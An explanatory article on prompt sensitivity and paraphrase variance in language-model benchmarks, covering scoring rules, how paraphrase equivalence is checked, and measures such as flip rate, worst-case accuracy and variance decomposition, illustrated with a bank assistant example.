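# Prompt sensitivity and paraphrase variance in language-model test results

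## What a test of a language model measures and what can vary

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's answers depend on features of a prompt that should not affect them, such as a question's layout, its wording or the order of the answer options. Paraphrase variance is the part of this that comes from rewording. Both matter for testing because a test usually presents each question in only one version, and readers tend to assume the result holds however the question is written.

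In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 which of ten listed vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry, though several of the ten letters are not vowels. The model chose Z, which has no such axis but is not a vowel. When a long string of irrelevant text preceded the same question, it chose E, the correct answer. A tester would have recorded a failure with the first prompt and a pass with the second, even though the question was worded identically. On other questions, the irrelevant text turned right answers into wrong ones.

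When a model passes a test in one phrasing, what can we conclude about how it would do when people ask the same thing in other words?

Suppose a bank builds a customer-service assistant on a language model. The assistant must state the fee for a late card payment, which is $25, and decline to give investment advice. The bank's testers type "What is the late fee?" and get $25. They type "Which stocks should I buy?" and get a polite refusal. But customers will ask for the same things in ways the testers have not tried. Some will write "how much do u charge if im late", or explain that the payment went out on the 3rd instead of the 1st and ask what that will cost. Another will mention an inheritance and ask what the bank would do in her place.

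### From items to a score

An item is one test question or request, apart from its wording. A phrasing is the specific text a tester uses to present an item to a model. For example, "What is the late fee?" is one phrasing of an item that asks for the late fee. A benchmark is a collection of items with a rule for telling good responses from bad ones. MMLU, a benchmark that appears in most of this literature, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from the humanities to the sciences.

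The model receives each test item as part of a longer prompt. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes the parts of this prompt in order: an instruction, some number of solved examples, and the item to be solved, with its answer field left empty for the model to fill. The solved examples are called few-shot examples, and a prompt without any is called zero-shot. For the bank, the instruction might be "Answer the customer's question about fees", followed by one example ("Question: What does a replacement card cost? Answer: $10") and then "Question: What is the late fee? Answer:". Only the final question changes from item to item. The text and layout that stay the same are called the prompt template.

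The model responds, a scoring rule turns the response into a 1 or a 0, and the benchmark score is the average:

accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

where s_i is the verdict on item i and N is the number of items. Each verdict comes from one phrasing inside one template. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, in *State of What Art?*, went through the large benchmarks of the early 2020s and found that MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM each had a single instruction template per task. The developers of GPT-4 and Gemini, among others, did not disclose which templates they had used at all.

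### From a response to a verdict

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A tester can use those probabilities directly or let the model write a reply and grade the reply.

Log-likelihood scoring uses them directly. The tester takes the prompt t, appends each answer option a in turn, and asks how probable the model finds it. As *MastermindEval* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, sets out, the score of an option is the sum over its tokens:

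log p(a | t) = log p(a₁ | t) + log p(a₂ | t, a₁) + … + log p(a_m | t, a₁, …, a_m₋₁)

The option with the highest sum of token log-probabilities counts as the model's answer. Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so long options tend to lose to short ones, and oddly worded options to common ones, regardless of which is correct. One correction subtracts the option's log-likelihood after an empty prompt; the evaluation software behind *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) computes both quantities. A tester can also score just the option's letter, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls far simpler to predict than a complete answer. All of these methods compare only the listed options, so a model can get credit for "B) $25" even if it would have written a different answer without them.

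The method needs the probabilities, which companies that serve models over the internet often withhold. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, had to leave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of its log-likelihood comparison for this reason.

If the model writes a reply instead, the result also depends on the temperature, T. The model produces a raw number z for each candidate token, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T). At T = 1, tokens are drawn from the model's own distribution. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so the reply is nearly the same every time.

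The tester then has to find the answer in the reply. If the test requires a fixed format, software can look for an exact match, and a reply that ignores the format usually counts as wrong even if its content is right. Less strict tests extract the answer from free text. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a procedure with two layers. Software first tries five text patterns in order, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. A small language model then reads the question and the reply and returns a letter, which takes precedence over the software's result. The second layer is useful because patterns of this kind would extract the letter D from "the answer depends on the card".

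Pattern matching can't check the bank's other duty. When a customer asks where to put her savings and the assistant writes four friendly sentences, someone must decide whether these amount to declining. Testers mostly leave this decision to a model judge, a language model with instructions for marking another model's response. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used, which also marked the vowel question, has to identify the reply's final answer, ignore any answers the reply considered and dropped, and compare the final answer with the reference. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) were more cautious with the factual questions in *Same Question, Different Answers*, running four judges and accepting a label only when at least three agreed, including the two they considered stronger. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) ran the judges for eight safety and refusal benchmarks at temperature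 0, which removes random sampling from the marking, but a judge is also a language model, so its marks can still depend on how its own prompt is worded.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the same set of replies scored between 54.59% and 90.37% under three rules for extracting answers. Researchers disagree about how much apparent sensitivity to phrasing is an effect of scoring.

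### What can vary while the item stays the same

A meaning-preserving change is a change to a prompt that should leave the correct response the same. The late-fee item allows at least these:

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Question: What is the late fee? | QUESTION - What is the late fee? |
| Option labels and order | A) $15 B) $25 C) $35 | (i) $35 (ii) $15 (iii) $25 |
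| Order of few-shot examples | Replacement card, then overdraft | Overdraft, then replacement card |
| Wording of the instruction | Answer the customer's question. | Reply to the query below. |
| Wording of the question | What is the late fee? | How much does the bank charge for paying late? |
| Typing errors | What is the late fee? | Waht is the late fe? |
| Tone | What is the late fee? | Hi! Could you kindly tell me what the late fee is? |
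| Added context | What is the late fee? | I've banked here since 2009 and I like the new app. What is the late fee? |

Most studies vary the factors in one or two of these rows and hold the rest fixed. Sclar and colleagues changed only layout (capitalization, separators, spacing and numbering style) and kept the choice and order of examples fixed because example order has its own effects. Faghih and colleagues reworded questions, some neutrally and some in one of seven tones such as formal, casual or supportive. Zhang and colleagues added context, which was either pseudo-words, random tokens, web pages, or a history of unrelated questions and answers. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of changes, with typing errors and broken words, stray characters around the prompt, additions such as personas and emotional phrases, and paraphrases.

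A prompt's wording can vary in syntax or in vocabulary. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) gives an MMLU item about the psychologist Abraham Maslow in three forms. In the original, the question is which approach expresses his idea that some motives matter more to survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The syntactic version keeps the words and rearranges the sentences, so that the idea "was proposed by Abraham Maslow". The lexical version keeps the structure and swaps in synonyms, which changes the correct option to "Ladder of necessities". This change is questionable because "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of a theory, and a student who knew the theory by name might reasonably hesitate over "Ladder of necessities". Whether two prompts are equivalent therefore needs to be tested separately.

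Choices from different rows can also be combined, so five choices in each of eight rows give 5⁸, or 390,625, versions of one item. Nobody tests every version, so the phrasings in any test are a sample that somebody chose. Sclar and colleagues sampled 10 layouts per task in their main analysis and 320 in a cheaper search on GPT-3.5. Mizrahi and colleagues had around 200 instruction templates per task.

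### Chance and difficulty

Two phrasings of a prompt can get different verdicts even when the wording has no effect. At any temperature above 0, a model can give different responses to the same prompt, which is called run-to-run variation. If a model answers an item correctly with probability p on each run, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for p = 0.9 and 50% for p = 0.5. A tester who sends each of two phrasings once will count every such disagreement as a flip, meaning a change between correct and incorrect from one phrasing to the other.

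This applies to the vowel question, since Zhang and colleagues ran their models at temperature 1. A single reply with and without padding would not show that the padding changed the answer, so they collected 20 replies to each bare question and two replies under each of ten different padding texts. They drew their examples from questions whose accuracy moved by more than 20%. They also estimated how much change chance alone would produce, by drawing both the "bare" and the "padded" samples from the bare replies, and subtracted that from their measures of instability. Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding, so that sampling could not explain a changed answer. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they describe their figure for the effect of phrasing as an upper bound.

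A model's score can stay the same across phrasings whether its errors come from hard items or from the phrasing. Suppose a model scores 70% on ten items under each of ten phrasings. It may get the same three items wrong every time because they are hard for it, or it may get each item wrong under three of the phrasings, with the failures spread evenly. In the first case the bank can find the three bad items and fix them, but in the second any customer may get the wrong fee. Real models seem to fall between these two cases. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the padding lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by only 2.1 points, but accuracy on the worst-hit tenth of the questions fell by an average of 26.2 points after the correction for chance.

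### From consistency tests to multi-prompt evaluation

Researchers raised this problem before there were chatbots to test. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) asked whether models such as Google's BERT, trained on large amounts of text to fill in missing words, could serve as stores of facts. Such a model should complete "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" with the same television network. The team assembled 328 such patterns for 38 kinds of fact and made the task easier by letting the models choose only among plausible answers. The larger BERT model was right 48.1% of the time on the standard patterns. It gave the same answer to 61.1% of pairs of paraphrases, and it was right under every pattern for only 29.5% of the facts. Consistency alone does not show accuracy, since a dummy rule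 that always named the most common answer was perfectly consistent but right only about 23% of the time.

Testing models that follow instructions added templates and few-shot examples to the things that can vary. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing only the layout of a prompt could shift the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model of that year, by as much as 76 points on a task. Mizrahi and colleagues then tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that the same model could rank best under one instruction and worst under an equivalent one. They concluded that "very little can be said" from a single instruction, and proposed multi-prompt evaluation, which runs many paraphrases of the template and reports a summary suited to the purpose. A developer who builds one product may care most about the best template, because the developer can choose which one to use. The bank can choose its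 own instructions to the assistant in this way, but not how its customers word their questions.

Work from 2026 has shifted from templates to the wording of individual questions, and from average scores to results on each question. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wordings and 38.4% when they took the majority verdict over paraphrases of each question, but the majority verdict differed from the original one on 13.9% of the questions.

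## When two prompts ask the same thing

Any test of paraphrases needs a rule for what counts as one. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) counts two texts as paraphrases if they mean the same thing, however much their wording and grammar differ. This definition doesn't specify how much two texts must have in common to mean the same thing, and studies of prompt sensitivity have answered this in at least four ways.

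### Four kinds of sameness

Two statements have the same truth conditions if no possible situation would make one true and the other false. Two questions match in this sense if they have the same true answers in every possible situation. "What is the late fee?" and "How much does the bank charge for paying late?" match, because if the bank raised the fee to $30, the true answer to both would become $30. Kostić and colleagues claim this equivalence for their rewritten benchmark items.

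Two prompts can have the same correct answer without asking the same thing. If the bank charges $25 for both late and returned payments, "What is the late fee?" and "What is the fee for a returned payment?" have the same correct answer, and a model that confuses the two fees will pass both. Romanou and colleagues define equivalent prompts as those with the same correct answer, but also require that the new prompt still contain the information needed to reach it.

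Two prompts can also have the same answer but require different reasoning. If a customer paid on the 3rd instead of the 1st and asks what that will cost, the answer is $25 if the bank allows no grace period, but the assistant first has to work out that the payment was late. Rewording can also remove a reasoning step. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a paraphrase of a problem in which someone had "five pen pals and stopped writing to two". The paraphrase includes the phrase "the remaining 3", so the paraphrasing model has already done the subtraction.

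Finally, a reasonable listener can understand two prompts as the same request. Wahle's example is "Can you pass the salt?", which is formally a question but works at the table like "Please pass me the salt." A customer who writes "Can you tell me the late fee?" wants to know the fee, so answering only "Yes" would be accurate but wouldn't help.

This is how five messages compare with "What is the late fee?":

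| Message | Truth conditions | Correct answer | Task | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the bank charge for paying late? | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| What is the fee for a returned payment? | Different | Same, by coincidence | Same kind of lookup | Different |
| I paid on the 3rd instead of the 1st. What will that cost? | Different | Same, without a grace period | Different | Much the same |
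| Can you tell me the late fee? | Different, read literally | Same | Same | Same |
| I lost my job last week. What is the late fee? | Same | Same | Same | Possibly different |

The message about the lost job is the hardest to classify. The fee and the question at the end are unchanged, but a good clerk might take the message as a request for help and mention a payment plan.

A change of style can also change which answer is appropriate. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) treats an instruction rewritten in a legal, academic or casual register as semantically equivalent to the original. But if a customer writes "State the charge applicable to delinquent payments under the cardholder agreement", the bank may reasonably suspect a dispute and quote the clause.

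### Small changes that add up

A tester may produce new phrasings by rewording earlier ones. Consider this chain:

1. Which stocks should I buy?
2. Which stocks would be good to buy?
3. Which stocks do people consider good to buy?
4. Which stocks do analysts consider good to buy?
5. Which stocks do analysts rate "buy"?

A hurried annotator who compares only neighbouring lines might accept every step in the chain, even though the first line is a request for investment advice, which the assistant must decline, and the last is a request for published ratings, which a bank might let the assistant look up.

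Automatic similarity scores have the same weakness. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with related content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. If each of the four steps turns the vector by that much in the same direction, the last line's vector ends up about 73 degrees from the first line's, a cosine of 0.30.

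Experiments with repeated rewording differ on how far texts drift. In one experiment in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly rephrased 30 news documents under instructions to preserve the full meaning. Measures of both wording and meaning deteriorated quickly, and they fell furthest when three different models worked in the same chain. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) used single sentences and paragraphs and found that, for most models, similarity to the original dropped at first and then levelled off. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both patterns under random sampling, with some chains continuing to drift and others settling into short cycles. Long chains don't always change the meaning, but comparing each phrasing with the original is safer than comparing it with the previous one.

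### Two published items

The Maslow item shows how a rewording can keep the answer but change the task. Kostić and colleagues told the model that swapped in synonyms to preserve domain-specific terminology, but in the example they print, it replaced the terminology anyway. Besides producing "Ladder of necessities", it turned "Expectancy-value" into "Anticipation-benefit" and "Goal-setting" into "Objective-establishing". The originals are terms of art in the psychology of motivation, and they lose their technical meaning when their parts are replaced with synonyms. Wahle makes a similar point about compounds such as "hotdog", which doesn't mean "warm dog".

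"Ladder of necessities" is still the best answer, since someone who knows Maslow's theory can translate the phrase back. But the original item tests whether a model knows what the theory is called, and the new one tests whether it can recognise the theory without its name. The truth conditions probably differ too, because no established approach is called the ladder of necessities. Kostić and colleagues found that synonyms lowered models' accuracy more than rearranged sentences did. Items like this could explain part of the difference, but how much is unknown because they report no human check of the rewritten items. For their reading-comprehension benchmark, they did tell the paraphrasing model to leave the answer string in the passage unaltered.

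The other item comes from BenchDrift, a system that generates rewordings and counts changed verdicts (Thakur, An and colleagues, *The Wording Effect*, 2026). The item starts from a school maths problem about four books on a shelf. The first is 31 mm thick and the second 50 mm. The third is 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth is twice as thick as the first. Their total thickness is 31 + 50 + 45 + 62 = 188 mm.

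One rewording replaces "second book" with "next book" and "third book" with "following book", so the problem now includes the sentence "The following book is 5 mm less thick than the next book". "The next book" could mean the second book or the one after the following book, which is the fourth. On the latter reading, the third book is 57 mm thick and the total is 200 mm. BenchDrift changes every mention of an entity together, which works for names like "John" but not for a word like "next", whose meaning depends on its position. Phi-4, one of the models under test, answered 188 mm, so the ambiguity did not affect the result here. If it had answered 200 mm, BenchDrift would have recorded a flip and attributed it to the model.

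Phi-4 did fail another version of the same problem, made up of smaller questions. Its first question is how much thinner the third book is than the second, which the original gives. The paper prints only parts of this version, and those parts contain no measurements. Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information. If the full version also lacks the measurements, that reply was correct.

To catch such cases, BenchDrift uses a validator model that checks whether a reader who saw only the new version would reach the same answer. By this standard, "30 minutes" and "half an hour" are equivalent, but "8 days" and "72 hours" are not, because 8 days is 192 hours. The rule works well for arithmetic with durations, but it would also accept a change from "How many minutes are there in half an hour?" to "How many minutes are there in 30 minutes?", even though the new question contains its own answer.

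### How researchers check equivalence

The safest method is to allow only changes that are very unlikely to alter what a prompt asks. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of school maths problems that differ in either the characters' names or the format of a number, such as "$5" and "5 dollars", and its procedure discards any pair that became ambiguous. These restrictions leave little doubt that the paired problems are equivalent, but the changes cover almost none of the ways a bank's customers vary their wording. For freer rewordings, researchers use similarity scores, entailment and fluency checks, model validators and human annotators.

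An embedding check accepts a pair of prompts if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above a threshold. Romanou and colleagues report an average of 0.962 for their changes other than paraphrases. But a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing its topic. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) tested this with embedding models of that time, when attack methods often used a threshold of about 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored as high as synonyms for the right one, so no threshold could separate valid changes from invalid ones.

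Two prompts may also have a high similarity score and still set different tasks. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies rewordings of the instructions given to model judges. Pairs of instructions had an average embedding similarity of 0.93, well above the customary threshold of 0.80. When three annotators rated whether the two instructions in each pair required the same evaluation task, the average was 76 out of 100. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the annotators' ratings give more reason to doubt that the tasks were the same than the similarity scores do.

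Entailment checks are stricter in principle. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick", but the reverse fails for anyone with a poodle, so a tester needs entailment in both directions. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, compute

M = min( P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x) )

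where x is the original, x′ is the new version and a small language model estimates the probabilities. Taking the smaller of the two means that a change fails if it either adds or drops information. They then accept anything with M above 0.08, a low bar that they chose to balance strictness against the number of test cases left.

One of their examples of an accepted change comes from a test that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. "It provides a fresh perspective" became "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", with an M of 0.65. The original does not entail that the perspective is terrible, so the entailment model was wrong. A classifier that switched from positive to negative would be right, but the test would count the switch as a failure. Entailment also doesn't apply directly to questions, because they are neither true nor false.

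Chen and Besenk added a fluency check because entailment models often accept broken grammar. The check uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and rejects a new version if its log perplexity exceeds the original's by more than 0.3, which is a rise of about 35% in perplexity. It can't detect a fluent sentence with a different meaning, and it may reject text that customers really write, such as "how much do u charge if im late".

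Crowd workers also judged a sample of the new versions. They judged that 94.7% of the versions that passed the entailment check kept the original label, compared with about 82% of all versions in the comparison. They also accepted 66 of the 108 versions that the check had rejected. These counts assume that the headings of the table's two error columns are swapped, because the counts produce the stated percentages only if they are. The workers judged 76.0% of the versions that passed the fluency check to be fluent.

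Many recent studies instead ask a large language model whether two texts mean the same. The model may wrongly approve any pair that looks nearly identical. *perturber* (2026), a service for generating rewordings, therefore reports the model's verdict together with edit distance, which measures how much of the text has changed. The model found the same meaning in every case of changed formatting or padding, but in only 74% of word-level changes. It found the same meaning in an average of 67% of cases across all types of change meant to preserve meaning, compared with 15% for changes meant to alter it.

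Validators are weakest when the paraphrases come from a search for failures. *SPARTA* (2025) deals with paraphrases designed to defeat image models that locate an object from a description. Among 310 hand-labelled pairs, its model-based paraphrase detector made most of its errors on pairs it had given the top score. Some of the accepted paraphrases read like riddles. Such a search keeps the phrasings that make the image model fail, and a phrasing that no longer asks for the same thing can easily do that.

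### What human checks add

Brittlebench has the most detailed validation among these studies, although its main figure comes from a model's judgments. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 examine 100 samples for each combination of six benchmarks and the four riskiest changes: typing errors, deleted function words, merged words and split words. They report that 99.8% of the samples kept all crucial information, with five failures in 2,400. The failures occurred when a change affected a word essential to the logic, such as when it split "greater than" or deleted an "of" or "to" that related two quantities.

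Three experts labelled 35 samples for each of the same combinations. They agreed with one another in 89.2% of cases, and the judge agreed with them in 94.0%. Because the judge almost never found a failure, most of the remaining 6% would be cases where the experts saw a loss of information and the judge did not, if both figures refer to the same yes-or-no question. The true failure rate for these changes could then be several percent, which is still low but well above 0.2%. The 99.8% figure also doesn't cover Brittlebench's paraphrases. Annotators rated those for quality on a five-point scale, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

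The gap between 99.8% and *perturber*'s 74% for word-level changes is probably partly due to what the judge was asked. Deleting a sentence's function words may change its meaning slightly but leave it answerable.

Faghih and colleagues kept a paraphrase only if all their model judges accepted it, applied an entailment filter, and had five annotators check about 1,250 pairs. Agreement was above 92% on each of four benchmarks and at least 95% on three. A few invalid pairs in a hundred could account for some of the changed answers, but the results stayed consistent as the team tightened the filters, so bad paraphrases probably don't explain most of the changes.

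Thakur and colleagues have not checked their validator, or the judge that marks the answers, against human judgments, and they call this the most important open question about their exact numbers. When they reran the study with other models in these roles, the average share of problems on which a model lost a correct answer fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%, but the ranking of models by fragility hardly changed. The reruns support the ranking more than the exact numbers, though the validators could all miss the same errors.

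Even rare paraphrasing errors matter when a study tries many phrasings of each problem. BenchDrift has about 20 accepted versions of each problem and counts a problem as lost if the model fails any of them. If 1% of accepted versions were invalid, independently of one another, about 18% of problems (1 − 0.99²⁰) would have at least one invalid version. If 5% were invalid, about 64% of problems would.

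Human judgment has its own limits. Wahle notes that people disagree about what counts as a paraphrase, and the answer often depends on context. An annotator who sees both versions side by side can also read the original's meaning into an unclear rewrite, while the model under test sees only the rewrite. BenchDrift's question about a reader who never saw the original avoids this problem, at least in principle. An annotator without training in psychology would also have no reason to object to "Anticipation-benefit".

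### Equivalence depends on what counts as correct

Let S(x) be the set of responses that a tester would accept for prompt x. Two prompts x and x′ are equivalent under that tester's specification if S(x) = S(x′). If no step in a chain of prompts changes this set, the first and last prompts are also equivalent, which a similarity score doesn't guarantee. In the chain about stocks, the set changes at the step where the bank starts to allow an answer, and only the bank can say which step that is.

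For some purposes, the specification also has to state which ability the item is meant to test. The two versions of the pen-pal problem have the same correct answer, but only the original tests whether the model can do the subtraction. Testers can treat the two as the same item if they care only about the reply, but not if they are measuring arithmetic.

The same goes for the customer who has lost her job. If the bank's rule only requires the reply to state the $25 fee, her message is another phrasing of the late-fee item. If the rule also requires the assistant to mention payment plans to customers in difficulty, her message is a different item, and a reply of "$25" fails it.

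## How sensitivity to phrasing is measured

After deciding which prompts are phrasings of the same item, a tester can put the results in a table with N rows, one for each item, and K columns, one for each phrasing. The entry y_ij is 1 if the model answers item i correctly under phrasing j and 0 if it doesn't. The average of column j, a_j, is the model's accuracy under that phrasing. The average of row i, q_i, is the share of phrasings under which the model answers that item correctly.

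Some measures of prompt sensitivity summarise the columns and others the rows. The two kinds can give opposite impressions of the same table.

### Accuracy under each phrasing

A tester who wants to know how far the choice of template could move a published score can compute the spread:

spread = max(a_1, …, a_K) − min(a_1, …, a_K)

The spread between the highest and lowest accuracy depends on only two templates, and testing more templates can raise it but never lower it. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) computes the standard deviation of accuracy across 12 templates, which uses the result from every template. If nine templates give 80% and a tenth gives 60%, the spread is 20 points and the standard deviation is 6. If five templates give 80% and five give 60%, the spread is still 20 points, but the standard deviation is 10.

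A tester who wants to know whether a ranking of models would survive a change of template needs a rank correlation. For M models under two templates, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6(d_1² + … + d_M²) / (M(M² − 1))

where d_m is the difference between model m's two ranks. It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. If only the second and third of four models change places, ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Hua and colleagues average ρ over all pairs of templates. The formula uses only ranks, so the result is 0.8 whether the two models are 0.1 points apart or 10, and a low correlation among nearly equal models may mean little.

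Column measures make sense only if a column means the same thing for every item, as it does when each column is a template. The third paraphrase of one question has no particular connection to the third paraphrase of another, so a tester who rewords individual questions has to group the paraphrases by type or work with the rows. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) is stricter, also requiring variants to share the same answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode. Hua and colleagues' templates wouldn't all qualify, because they vary the answer format, for example between letters and numbers.

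### Verdicts on each item

Suppose the bank tests four items under two phrasings, and each phrasing gets a different two items right:

| Item | Phrasing A | Phrasing B | Item's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fee | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Replacement card | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Overdraft fee | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Returned payment | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | |

The spread and standard deviation are both zero, so the model looks insensitive to phrasing. Yet every item flips. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, warn about this pattern and propose a score for each item. It is the average difference between verdicts over all pairs of phrasings:

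S_i = (sum of |y_ij − y_ik| over all pairs j < k) / (K(K − 1)/2)

Averaged over items, this is the flip rate for two randomly chosen phrasings, or how often two of the bank's customers who ask the same thing would get different verdicts. It is 1 in the example. If a model gets an item right under c of K phrasings, c(K − c) of the pairs disagree, so a single failure in 12 phrasings makes 11 of the 66 pairs disagree, a rate of about 0.17. Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model highly robust if its average is below 0.1. When a judge grades replies between 0 and 1, the same formula gives the expected difference in quality.

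A flip rate doesn't show which phrasing did better. Thakur and colleagues therefore count gains as well as lost correct answers. A problem counts as gained if the model fails the original and answers at least one reworded version correctly. Worst-case accuracy is the share of items answered correctly under every phrasing, and best-case accuracy is the share answered correctly under at least one. Hence

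worst-case = accuracy on the original − share lost

best-case = accuracy on the original + share gained

If phrasing A is the original, the bank's model loses half its items and gains the other half, so its worst-case accuracy is 0% and its best-case accuracy is 100%. The accuracy of the worst template, which is a separate measure, is still 50%.

Thakur and colleagues interpret a gain as a sign of a capability that the original wording hid, but a model can also gain an item by guessing. If it guessed independently among four options for each of 20 phrasings, it would get the item right at least once with probability 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. Best-case accuracy on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence of knowledge.

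### Dividing the variance

The variance of all the 0s and 1s in the table has two parts:

Var(Y) = variance over items of q_i + mean over items of q_i(1 − q_i)

The variance of the item averages is large when some items are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The remaining term is the average of the variances within each item, which are zero for items that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. In the bank's table, half of the entries are 1s, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. All four item averages are 0.5, so the variance between items is zero and all of the 0.25 is within items. If the model had got the same two items right under both phrasings, accuracy and spread would be unchanged, but all of the 0.25 would be between items.

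Romanou and colleagues report the within-item part as a share of the total and call it the brittleness score. To combine several benchmarks, they add up the parts before dividing. A tester can use the score to tell whether a model's errors depend more on the phrasing or on the item.

A model with a higher brittleness score can have fewer flips. Suppose one model gets each item right under 95% of phrasings. Because all its items are equally easy, its variance of 0.0475 lies entirely within items, and its brittleness score is 100%. Another model gets half the items right under 90% of phrasings and the other half under 10%. Its variance is 0.09 within items and 0.16 between items, so its score is 36%. Yet two random phrasings disagree on 18% of items for the second model, compared with 9.5% for the first.

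For 0/1 verdicts, the average of Zhuo and colleagues' score is 2K/(K − 1) times the within-item variance, and Fleiss' kappa is 1 minus K/(K − 1) times the brittleness score for a single benchmark. Hua and colleagues use kappa to measure how much templates agree beyond chance. In the bank's table, kappa is −1, the value for complete disagreement.

### Worst-case accuracy and the number of phrasings

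Worst-case accuracy can only stay the same or fall as a tester adds phrasings. Suppose a model fails each phrasing of each item independently with probability 5%. Its accuracy is 95% under any one phrasing, but the expected share of items it gets right under all K is 0.95^K:

| Phrasings | Items always correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |

A model that always fails the same 5% of items and passes the rest also has an accuracy of 95%, and its worst-case accuracy stays at 95% however many phrasings are used. So how far worst-case accuracy falls depends on how failures are distributed over items, and a worst-case figure means little unless the tester also gives the number of phrasings.

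The expected flip rate over random pairs doesn't change with the number of phrasings. For the model with independent failures, it is 9.5% with two phrasings or 20. That is low enough to count as highly robust by Zhuo and colleagues' threshold, even though the model would answer only about a third of the items correctly under all 20 phrasings. Both figures are correct, because the flip rate measures how often two customers who ask the same question in different words would get one right answer and one wrong one, while worst-case accuracy measures how often 20 customers would all get the right answer.

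Thakur and colleagues used random subsets of their rewordings to measure how the number of problems that flip depends on the number of rewordings tried. With the full set, 67.2% of problems flipped at least once. Of those problems, 30% flipped with one rewording (about 20% of all problems), 74% with five (about 50%) and 93% with ten (about 62%). If every problem had the same 20% chance of flipping under each rewording, five rewordings would have flipped about two-thirds of all problems rather than half, so some problems were probably much more likely to flip than others. In this analysis, they put the full set at roughly 13 rewordings per problem, but they report about 20 elsewhere.

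The number of rewordings per problem also ranged from 3 to 92, and MMLU problems tended to have more than the maths problems. Differences in worst-case accuracy between the benchmarks therefore partly reflect how many chances a model had to get each problem wrong.

A tester can make items comparable by computing worst-case accuracy for a fixed number m of phrasings. If the model got an item right under c of K phrasings, the probability that it got the item right under all of m phrasings chosen at random from the K is C(c, m)/C(K, m), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The tester then averages this probability over items. An item that the model got right under 19 of 20 phrasings scores 0 at m = 20 and 0.75 at m = 5.

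### Repeated runs

A table with one reply in each cell mixes the effect of wording with run-to-run variation. Suppose three models each get an item right 90% of the time, averaged over many phrasings:

| Model | Chance of a correct reply | Variance from wording | Run-to-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% under every phrasing | 0 | 0.09 |
| B | 100% under half the phrasings, 80% under the rest | 0.01 | 0.08 |
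| C | 100% under nine phrasings in ten, 0% under the tenth | 0.09 | 0 |

If a tester sends each phrasing once, about 90% of each of the three models' verdicts are correct, and the variance within the item is about 0.09. This variance comes entirely from chance for model A and entirely from wording for model C. One run per phrasing measures the combined variance from chance and wording, so it gives only an upper bound on the wording effect.

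Romanou and colleagues set out the full division. Let p_ij be the probability of a correct reply to item i under phrasing j, and let p_i be its average over phrasings. Then

Var(Y) = variance over items of p_i
+ mean over items of the variance of p_ij across phrasings
+ mean over items and phrasings of p_ij(1 − p_ij)

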